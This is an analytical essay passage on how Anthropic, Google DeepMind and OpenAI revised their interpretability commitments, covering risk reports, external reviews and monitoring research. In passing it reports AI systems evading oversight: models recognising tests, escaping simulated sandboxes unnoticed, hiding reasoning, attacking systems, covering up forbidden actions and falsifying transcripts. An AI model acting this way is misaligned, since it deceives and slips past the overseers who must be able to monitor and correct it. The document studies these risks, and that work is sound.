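Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. It required Anthropic to write an affirmative case once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them. Interpretability could have supplied some of the evidence, but the policy did not specify which methods to use.

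### Version 3 separates the method from the claim

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and ended the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

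Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions interpretability once, in the company's plan for automated R&D, the point at which AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it will perform alignment assessments of a model's behaviour and tendencies, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The changelog lists four updates since version 3.0 and describes no change to this use of interpretability.

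The industry recommendations for the same threshold call for a "strong argument" that either nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or by accident, or the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic adds that the standard of evidence should be very high, because by then AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it.

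In 2023 Anthropic imagined that researchers would use interpretability to show that a model was safe. It now plans to use interpretability without specifying what the results must show. It also recommends that developers show their models are safe, but it does not tie this to interpretability or any other method, so a team can carry out the whole interpretability plan without meeting the recommendation.

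A conditional version of the old commitment remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

Anthropic says it expects to carry out its company plans whatever others do. According to a footnote, the column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. For interpretability, the related document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". What the footnote calls a commitment is therefore, in this case, a goal that the company was free to change.

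### The goal due on October 1

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution describes the kind of entity the company wants Claude to be and the principles it hopes Claude will follow. Anthropic planned to check its training data against the constitution and run systematic alignment assessments, both by October 1.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the assessments would use both interpretability and other techniques. The company would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had high confidence in the other parts of the assessment goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. One worry was that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before release.

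The standard was much lower than the one Anthropic had suggested in 2023, but it was well chosen because it measures interpretability by what it adds to behavioural evaluation. When Anthropic revised the goal in July, it clarified only the deadline for updating the public constitution and did not change the wording on interpretability.

Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after the deadline. Its closing statement covers some parts of the original goal much better than others.

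| What Anthropic set out to do | What it reported on October 19 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | It had done so | Met |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely | Tried, then dropped |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Interpretability is "an important part" of the method, and all recent system cards include evidence from it | Met |
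| Get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | Nothing specific | Unknown |
| "Thoroughly" test its alignment arguments, probably on deliberately misaligned models | It had run and published such tests, "though not as extensively as we had intended" | Partly met |
| Assess much more capable models before public release, and risky internal models within a reasonable time | It reports a score for alignment with the constitution "for all assessed models" | Unclear, because Anthropic doesn't say which models it assessed or when |

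Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had added anything to its behavioural tests, which is the most important question here. Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and risks, and interpretability evidence can appear in every card without adding anything if each problem it reveals was already visible in the model's behaviour. Anthropic could have settled the question by describing one problem that its behavioural tests had missed, or one conclusion that interpretability had changed.

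The system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, contains such evidence. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns linked to recognising that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This intervention showed that ordinary testing would have given too favourable a picture in those cases. But the work predates the goal, so it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic met the goal in 2026. It also corrected a behavioural test, which falls short of showing that a model has no dangerous tendencies.

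The worry about timing seems to have been at least partly unfounded. Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases, so if all the recent cards contain interpretability evidence, researchers must have finished some of the analysis before release, though it is unknown how much they had to leave out.

The same day, Anthropic published a report on its goal of automating the search for jailbreaks. The company compared its system with bug-bounty participants on eight questions for each of three generations of biological weapons safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic marked this goal "Completed", whereas it marked the alignment goal "Retired".

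In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will strive to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It said it retired this goal to spend more time reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment. That may well be true, since its interpretability team announced new priorities of its own in December. But Anthropic had been only moderately confident in the interpretability part of the goal and then didn't report how that part went, so an outsider can't tell whether it retired the goal because its priorities had changed or because it had missed it.

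The abandoned check of the training data has a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic stopped running it because it found nothing new, which is sensible if the existing reviews are good. But the check looked for egregious conflicts with the constitution that Claude could detect, so its clean results are weak evidence that the data had no subtler ones.

The retired goal became more relevant on November 10, when Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the automated R&D threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

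Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold at which its policy calls for assessments that meaningfully incorporate interpretability. The October roadmap still included systematic alignment audits in what the company expected to have in place by then. Anthropic had retired its only dated goal for this use of interpretability three weeks before the declaration.

### What the risk reports rely on

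Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining why it considers its models safe enough to keep developing and deploying. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the interpretability evidence in the report is supposed to inform that decision.

The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the version 2.2 threshold for automating research, and said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the roadmap that month, it nevertheless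 stated that alignment assessments and monitoring were sufficient to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, none of which mentions interpretability. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments on deliberately bad training, an examination of the models' actual training, and the alignment assessment.

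Interpretability has a small formal role, as one input to the alignment assessment. It could matter more than that role suggests, because Anthropic's safeguards are weakest against unknown misalignment that pervades a model, which is the kind of problem the assessment most needs to rule out. The company considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known, or when it is unknown but appears only in certain contexts. For pervasive unknown misalignment, it considers mitigation only "somewhat likely".

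The four supports may not be independent either. If recent models can recognise tests, both the alignment assessment and some of the experience with earlier models may look too favourable. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised this concern in March. In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that its "primary disagreement" was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because a model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the results. The strength of a clean result as evidence against misalignment depends on this sensitivity. METR could doubt it without having found any misalignment, and Anthropic could not easily resolve that doubt by running more tests of the same kind.

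METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gave as its best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, as Anthropic had claimed. The reviewers believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

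The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The review's criticism is more persuasive than its agreement because a reviewer who needs permission to publish has little to gain from being harsh.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk, but the reasons for it matter because some will hold for longer than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned and a 1 percent chance of being able to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 2,000. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to carry out such sabotage, the combined chance rises to 1 in 40, even though the chance of misalignment is still 5 percent. To get back to 1 in 2,000, Anthropic would need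 evidence that lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.1 percent.

The policy anticipates this change, stating that an early argument against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that later ones will probably also need evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Interpretability is one of the few methods that might provide such evidence when behaviour is no longer a reliable guide. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

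METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), suggests the shift may be close. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

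### Should a company be able to change its goals?

Anthropic defends flexible goals partly on the grounds that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. It also argues that nobody can yet say in detail which evaluations or safeguards will matter for future models, and it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It hopes that public goals will still act as a "forcing function", pushing departments to coordinate on work that conflicts with their commercial priorities.

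Interpretability is a good example of why a fixed list might go wrong. If Anthropic had written a specific method into ASL-4 in 2023, the requirement might have been impossible to meet, or researchers might have met it with a technique that later proved unreliable. The roadmap has also produced some successes, including the automated search for jailbreaks and a prototype for verifying that a model's outputs come from the expected model.

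In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the change from version 2.2 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new policy is built on flexibility and a "strong argument", and Anthropic can change its contents whenever it likes. His criticism about broken promises resembles Brown's point that a failed promise often harms people other than those who made it.

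The dispute resurfaced in October when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also argued that people should judge Anthropic by its whole record, including commercially costly choices such as strict safeguards against biological misuse.

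Mowshowitz's objection applies more strongly to the promise to pause than to interpretability. Anthropic promised to pause, but it only ever said that it might require interpretability, so anyone who treated the 2023 sentence as a guarantee misread it.

A company might need the flexibility to change a goal, but that is no reason to leave out the result. Anthropic could have retired the October goal and still told readers whether interpretability had added anything to its behavioural tests. It can still do so in its next risk report, which should appear by February 2027 because reports are due at least every six months. The policy requires each report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet.

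Flexibility can also make a company more cautious than its rules require. Version 3.1 of the policy clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when it doesn't have to. On November 30 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Early versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. A voluntary pause may last just as long, but outsiders have less basis for objecting if it ends too soon.

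### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers never tied release so closely to interpretability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows several kinds of argument that a possibly misaligned model is safe enough. For instance, OpenAI can argue that the model can't cause severe harm on its own, or that people and other systems can oversee it effectively.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, as an early safeguard against deception. It said that models capable of harmful reasoning that this monitoring can't catch might need further safeguards, and that researchers were still developing them. Interpretability could contribute to those safeguards, but neither this framework nor Anthropic's made an interpretability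 result a condition for release.

Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify delaying a model's release. If a new model deceives its testers or goes beyond the tasks that users have authorised, the developer doesn't need to know which computations caused the behaviour. A model that passes the same tests is a harder case, because it may be well behaved or it may have recognised the tests. When Anthropic wrote about ASL-4 in 2023, it hoped that developers could use interpretability to distinguish between these possibilities.

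## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability research

OpenAI set itself a deadline almost two years before Anthropic did. In July 2023 it started a programme called Superalignment, which had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The researchers planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and they counted on automated interpretability to help check it. Other models would search the system's internals for anything suspicious, because there would be too many components for people to examine by hand.

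OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and guessed what the neuron responded to. The guess was scored by how accurately GPT-4 could use it alone to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

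OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. The team ended before its four-year deadline of July 2027, so nobody found out whether automated interpretability would have been ready in time.

### DeepMind tests its own method

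Google DeepMind researchers changed their approach partly because of their own experiments. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to get a readable version of any activation. For most of that time, they judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could reconstruct activations with a given number of components. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

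In March 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reported a more direct test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers trained detectors on one collection of prompts and tested them on others that looked different, including jailbreaks. They expected autoencoders to do well. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidents of the training data, such as the typical length of a harmful prompt. A detector built from a few meaningful components should be less likely to do that.

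The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder component couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 components fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

One more experiment suggested a reason. Write the activation as *x* = *x̂* + *e*, where *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction and *e* is whatever it leaves out. A probe with weights *w* computes

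*w*·*x* = *w*·*x̂* + *w*·*e*,

and a detector that sees only the reconstruction loses the last term. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on reconstructions, these also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Apparently some of the information about harmful intent was in the part that the autoencoder threw away.

Barez and colleagues list other weaknesses. Some components never activate, some duplicate one another, and two autoencoders with different random starting settings can learn different components. Another weakness is "feature absorption", in which a specific component takes over cases that belong to a general one, so a component for dogs might not activate on the word "poodle". This would be a serious flaw in a safety tool, because a component for deception could look right on most examples and miss one kind entirely.

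The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this. Its result is solid but fairly narrow, because the researchers could name the property in advance and had labelled examples of it, the conditions that suit probes best. An auditor looking for a problem nobody has anticipated has no such examples. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as "a valuable tool".

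### Pragmatic interpretability

The larger change came in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". Even near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, and the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. They didn't say the goal was impossible or that others should drop it.

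The team now works directly on problems it thinks matter for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It looks for problems where its skills give it an advantage over other safety researchers. It also follows a rule it calls "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and developing more complicated ones only when those fail. The team readily admits that much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability.

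The researchers measure progress with proxy tasks, which they can test today in place of goals they can't test yet. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the team believe they were closer to the goal. Detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts met this standard and reducing reconstruction error did not, which is why the team learned more from one detection experiment than from months of improving reconstruction scores. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but then they have to validate what they find on a proxy task.

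Their main example was Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, but when a team led by Jack Lindsey partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some of the model's awareness remained and the intervention may have had side effects. The result still showed that the 0 percent figure was unreliable, and Lindsey's team could show this without understanding the rest of the model.

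This is a real success, but it falls well short of what people once hoped for. In a podcast quoted in the forum post *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he had given up on achieving more because he didn't "see a realistic world where we understand enough" for the robust guarantees some people want.

Several readers thought the team was making a mistake or had made one years earlier. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to judging research by its expected impact within ten years or so. He thought the most important breakthroughs come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Dan Hendrycks, who had criticised the field that May, thanked Nanda for changing course openly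 when "most people pivot quietly", and added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to keeping only the interpretability methods that beat tests of a model's outputs, which take fewer resources than looking inside the model. Researchers who do this will select methods for beating those tests, whether or not the methods taught them anything about the model. They would also drop a method that needs five years to mature, because it would lose every comparison before then.

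This seems right to me as a description of the risk to a whole field, and less worrying for one team in it.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability in 2025 and 100 to 200 worked on reverse engineering, so most of the field was still pursuing the older aim.

### Anthropic's turn to nearer-term work

Anthropic's interpretability team, the best-known group pursuing that older aim, had tried for years to break models into interpretable components and describe how the components interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalise.

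A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly about demand for explanations of incidents. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way. The team answers these questions by changing the context, running the model again, examining its activations and looking for the components involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in locating components linked to misalignment, which is close to what OpenAI had in mind in 2023.

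His other main reason is that overseers may soon learn less from what models write.

### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and, if possible, its chain of thought. This works well when the monitored model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, because it will then probably write down any plan to do something forbidden. It works less well if the model can do the same reasoning in its activations.

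The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell what an AI system is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

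The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would hide something without being told to.

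The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

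Developers have seen a similar trend in their own models. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Written reasoning is still valuable, as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July shows. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the monitor wasn't running. Outside investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of those they evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and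 Henry found no mention of interpretability in either their report or OpenAI's.

So Anthropic has good reason to want another source of evidence. But AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, and needing a replacement doesn't make one more likely to work. In a shift Van Lente would recognise, interpretability is changing from something that might help into something that developers require, because visible reasoning is becoming less reliable.

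### Turning activations into words

The most promising replacements translate a model's internal activity into text. One of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, uses a table of how much a slight change to each number in an earlier layer changes each number in a later layer. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts, then use the average to turn an activation in the middle of the model into a list of words. In the Dallas example, if the lens works, "Texas" should appear on the list before the model writes "Austin".

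Some positions are noisy enough to distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, this version showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

A second tool writes whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the error

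‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

small. The first copy can't pass the numbers along directly, so it has to put as much information as it can into words. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 method, in which GPT-4 tested an explanation by using it to predict a neuron's activity, except that the models now learn to write better explanations.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents assigned to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. Amodei had reported no such comparison in 2025, but researchers had planted the flaw in both cases.

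Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. Training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, but does not directly reward them for being true or for meaning the same thing to a person as to the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the tool can invent the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. People may also trust a fluent sentence about a model's intentions more than a number from a probe.

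Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitors that it runs on models in actual use. Lindsey writes that they can catch problems other monitors miss but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable a monitor needs to be at this scale. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day and secretly misbehaves in 1,000 of them. A monitor that catches half of these cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other conversations will miss 500 cases and produce about 10,500 alarms, of which 500 are real. The monitor would be useful to someone who can investigate every alarm, but a day with few alarms would not be enough to conclude that the model behaved well.

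### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October, two months before Anthropic's update, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, gave the ambitious goal new support by arguing that interpretability researchers had misread their early evidence.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers can learn little from a neuron's activity until they separate those concepts, and they need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to do it.

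Cammarata thinks the untangling was mostly unnecessary. In InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should mix unrelated things together, but the neurons in his smaller networks covered broader categories instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

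Cammarata also returned to the circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, which introduced superposition to the field. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recombine the car feature. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does this.

The results for language models matter more for safety. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger recent model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones, with 2 to 4 percent unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one function that expanded. One neuron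 first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If Cammarata is right, the failure of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence against the ambitious goal than it seemed. DeepMind's researchers would have shown that one way of untangling a network works badly, but the network may not have needed untangling. Researchers could study the original neurons and avoid the errors that a second network introduces.

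Cammarata's essay warrants caution because Goodfire sells interpretability tools and he himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. He also notes that the percentages depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activity and on what counts as one job. Even on his figures, the unexplained remainder is large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, each with a positive and a negative side, and 2 to 4 percent of those sides is about 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody can yet explain. Whether this matters depends on where dangerous behaviour sits, which is still unsettled.

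The choice of test material could matter even more. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unusual situations, so neurons that make sense on ordinary text may not help them. The post calls for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, strange sequences that confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests, as a fair minimum standard, that an explanation of the neurons should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

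A safety team that knows what each neuron responds to still needs to know how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision, because a model could do something harmful with neurons that each have a harmless function. Cammarata's findings are a good reason to keep funding the ambitious work, but they don't yet give a safety team a detector to compare with a simple probe.

### What happened to the promises

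In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think the field offers a path to safer systems, but write that it is "not clear if the current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient" for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They warn of false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations, and also of tools that fail in deployment, malicious uses and money that might have done more good elsewhere. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many. This view is compatible with the work that DeepMind and Anthropic now do, though it is more modest than the idea of an MRI for AI.

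OpenAI disbanded the team, and its promise lapsed without being revised. DeepMind's researchers reduced their promise from understanding a whole model to solving particular problems, and set no new date. The new promise is easier to check because anyone can test whether a method beats a simple probe on a stated task.

Anthropic's team changed what it promised and added a timeframe. Its earlier promise of full understanding had no deadline, but the new timeframe is 6 to 18 months from December 2026, or June 2027 to June 2028. This overlaps with the company's goal of "reliably" detecting most model problems by 2027. Lindsey's assessment doesn't show that Anthropic will miss that goal, because a tool can catch most problems and still be too unreliable to serve as the main defence. But the goal does require reliability, and the people building the tools say the tools lack it, with at most thirteen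 months left.

None of these changes appears to have led a company to alter a governance document. DeepMind's safety framework had never made interpretability a condition for release, so no one had to revise it when the company's researchers changed direction. This may be why they could abandon their promise so easily, even though Van Lente's theory predicts that an accepted promise will be hard to drop. Anthropic had a roadmap goal for interpretability with a target date, but it retired that goal six weeks before the team's update and gave a different reason.

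Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July, still says that alignment assessments will meaningfully incorporate *mechanistic* interpretability. Natural language autoencoders describe what an activation contains, but they don't trace how the model computed it or what the model does with it next. An assessment that relied on these autoencoders might be more useful than one built on circuits, but Anthropic would have to decide whether it satisfies the policy's wording.

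## What governments were told about interpretability, and what they funded

In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the US president, the US Senate and the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow a model's reasoning. The claim was false, and two of the people behind it later admitted this. It was also much more confident than the promises of Google DeepMind's researchers, who lowered theirs in 2025 after their methods fell short in tests.

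### The claim that the problem was solved

The firm's letter to President Joe Biden came a few days after his October 30, 2023 executive order on AI. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023) described the letter that week as a warning about restrictions on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. According to the Press Herald, the signatories included the heads of two AI startups, Replit and Mistral. Mistral releases open models, and Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round for it the following month.

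Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry into language models that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the black box, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used the same sentence elsewhere, and *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes it. The firm's submission to the inquiry, *written evidence on Large Language Models*, also warned that "overbearing regulations" would weaken the West against China.

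The Senate heard a slightly different version on December 6, at a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado, a partner at the firm, argued against banning open-source AI or requiring developers to obtain licences. He told the senators that the industry's recent advances "have now solved this problem".

Casado's argument depended on this claim. He compared open-source AI to open-source software, which is safer because thousands of people can read every line and report flaws. The reasoning works for a payroll program, but a published language model consists mostly of billions of parameters that nobody can read. If the model remains a black box, reviewers have to rely heavily on testing its behaviour, and the comparison with software is much weaker.

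Casado could have made the better argument that open models let independent researchers record and change activations, which they usually can't do with a model they reach through a company's website. That is a good reason to protect open models, but using it would have meant conceding that the problem still exists, because it presents openness as a way of working on the problem.

Casado didn't name the advances he had in mind, and the best-known results of that year don't support him. OpenAI's automated method had found good explanations for very few of GPT-2's neurons. Anthropic's main paper on sparse autoencoders, published in October, studied a one-layer language model.

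Interpretability researchers objected strongly. Neel Nanda said that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known" the statement was false, and that it was too far from the truth to be a reasonable misunderstanding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had no reason to make AI sound more mysterious than it was, told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

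When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the sentence "clearly incorrect" and added that he didn't care much about the issue. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They campaign on the other side of the argument, but Casado's written statement confirms the main point.

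MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts mistakes like this, since investors use research results without having watched the experiments go wrong. It fits Casado fairly well, but not Yann LeCun, another signatory, who had spent decades building neural networks and led AI research at Meta. Nor does it fit Carmack, who wasn't certain and hadn't checked. A long list of signatures can make a claim look well supported even when few signatories have thought about it.

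### Whether officials believed it

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that people call these models black boxes because it isn't always possible to trace how an input produces an output. The committee gave this as one reason to question how quickly critical infrastructure should come to depend on them. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

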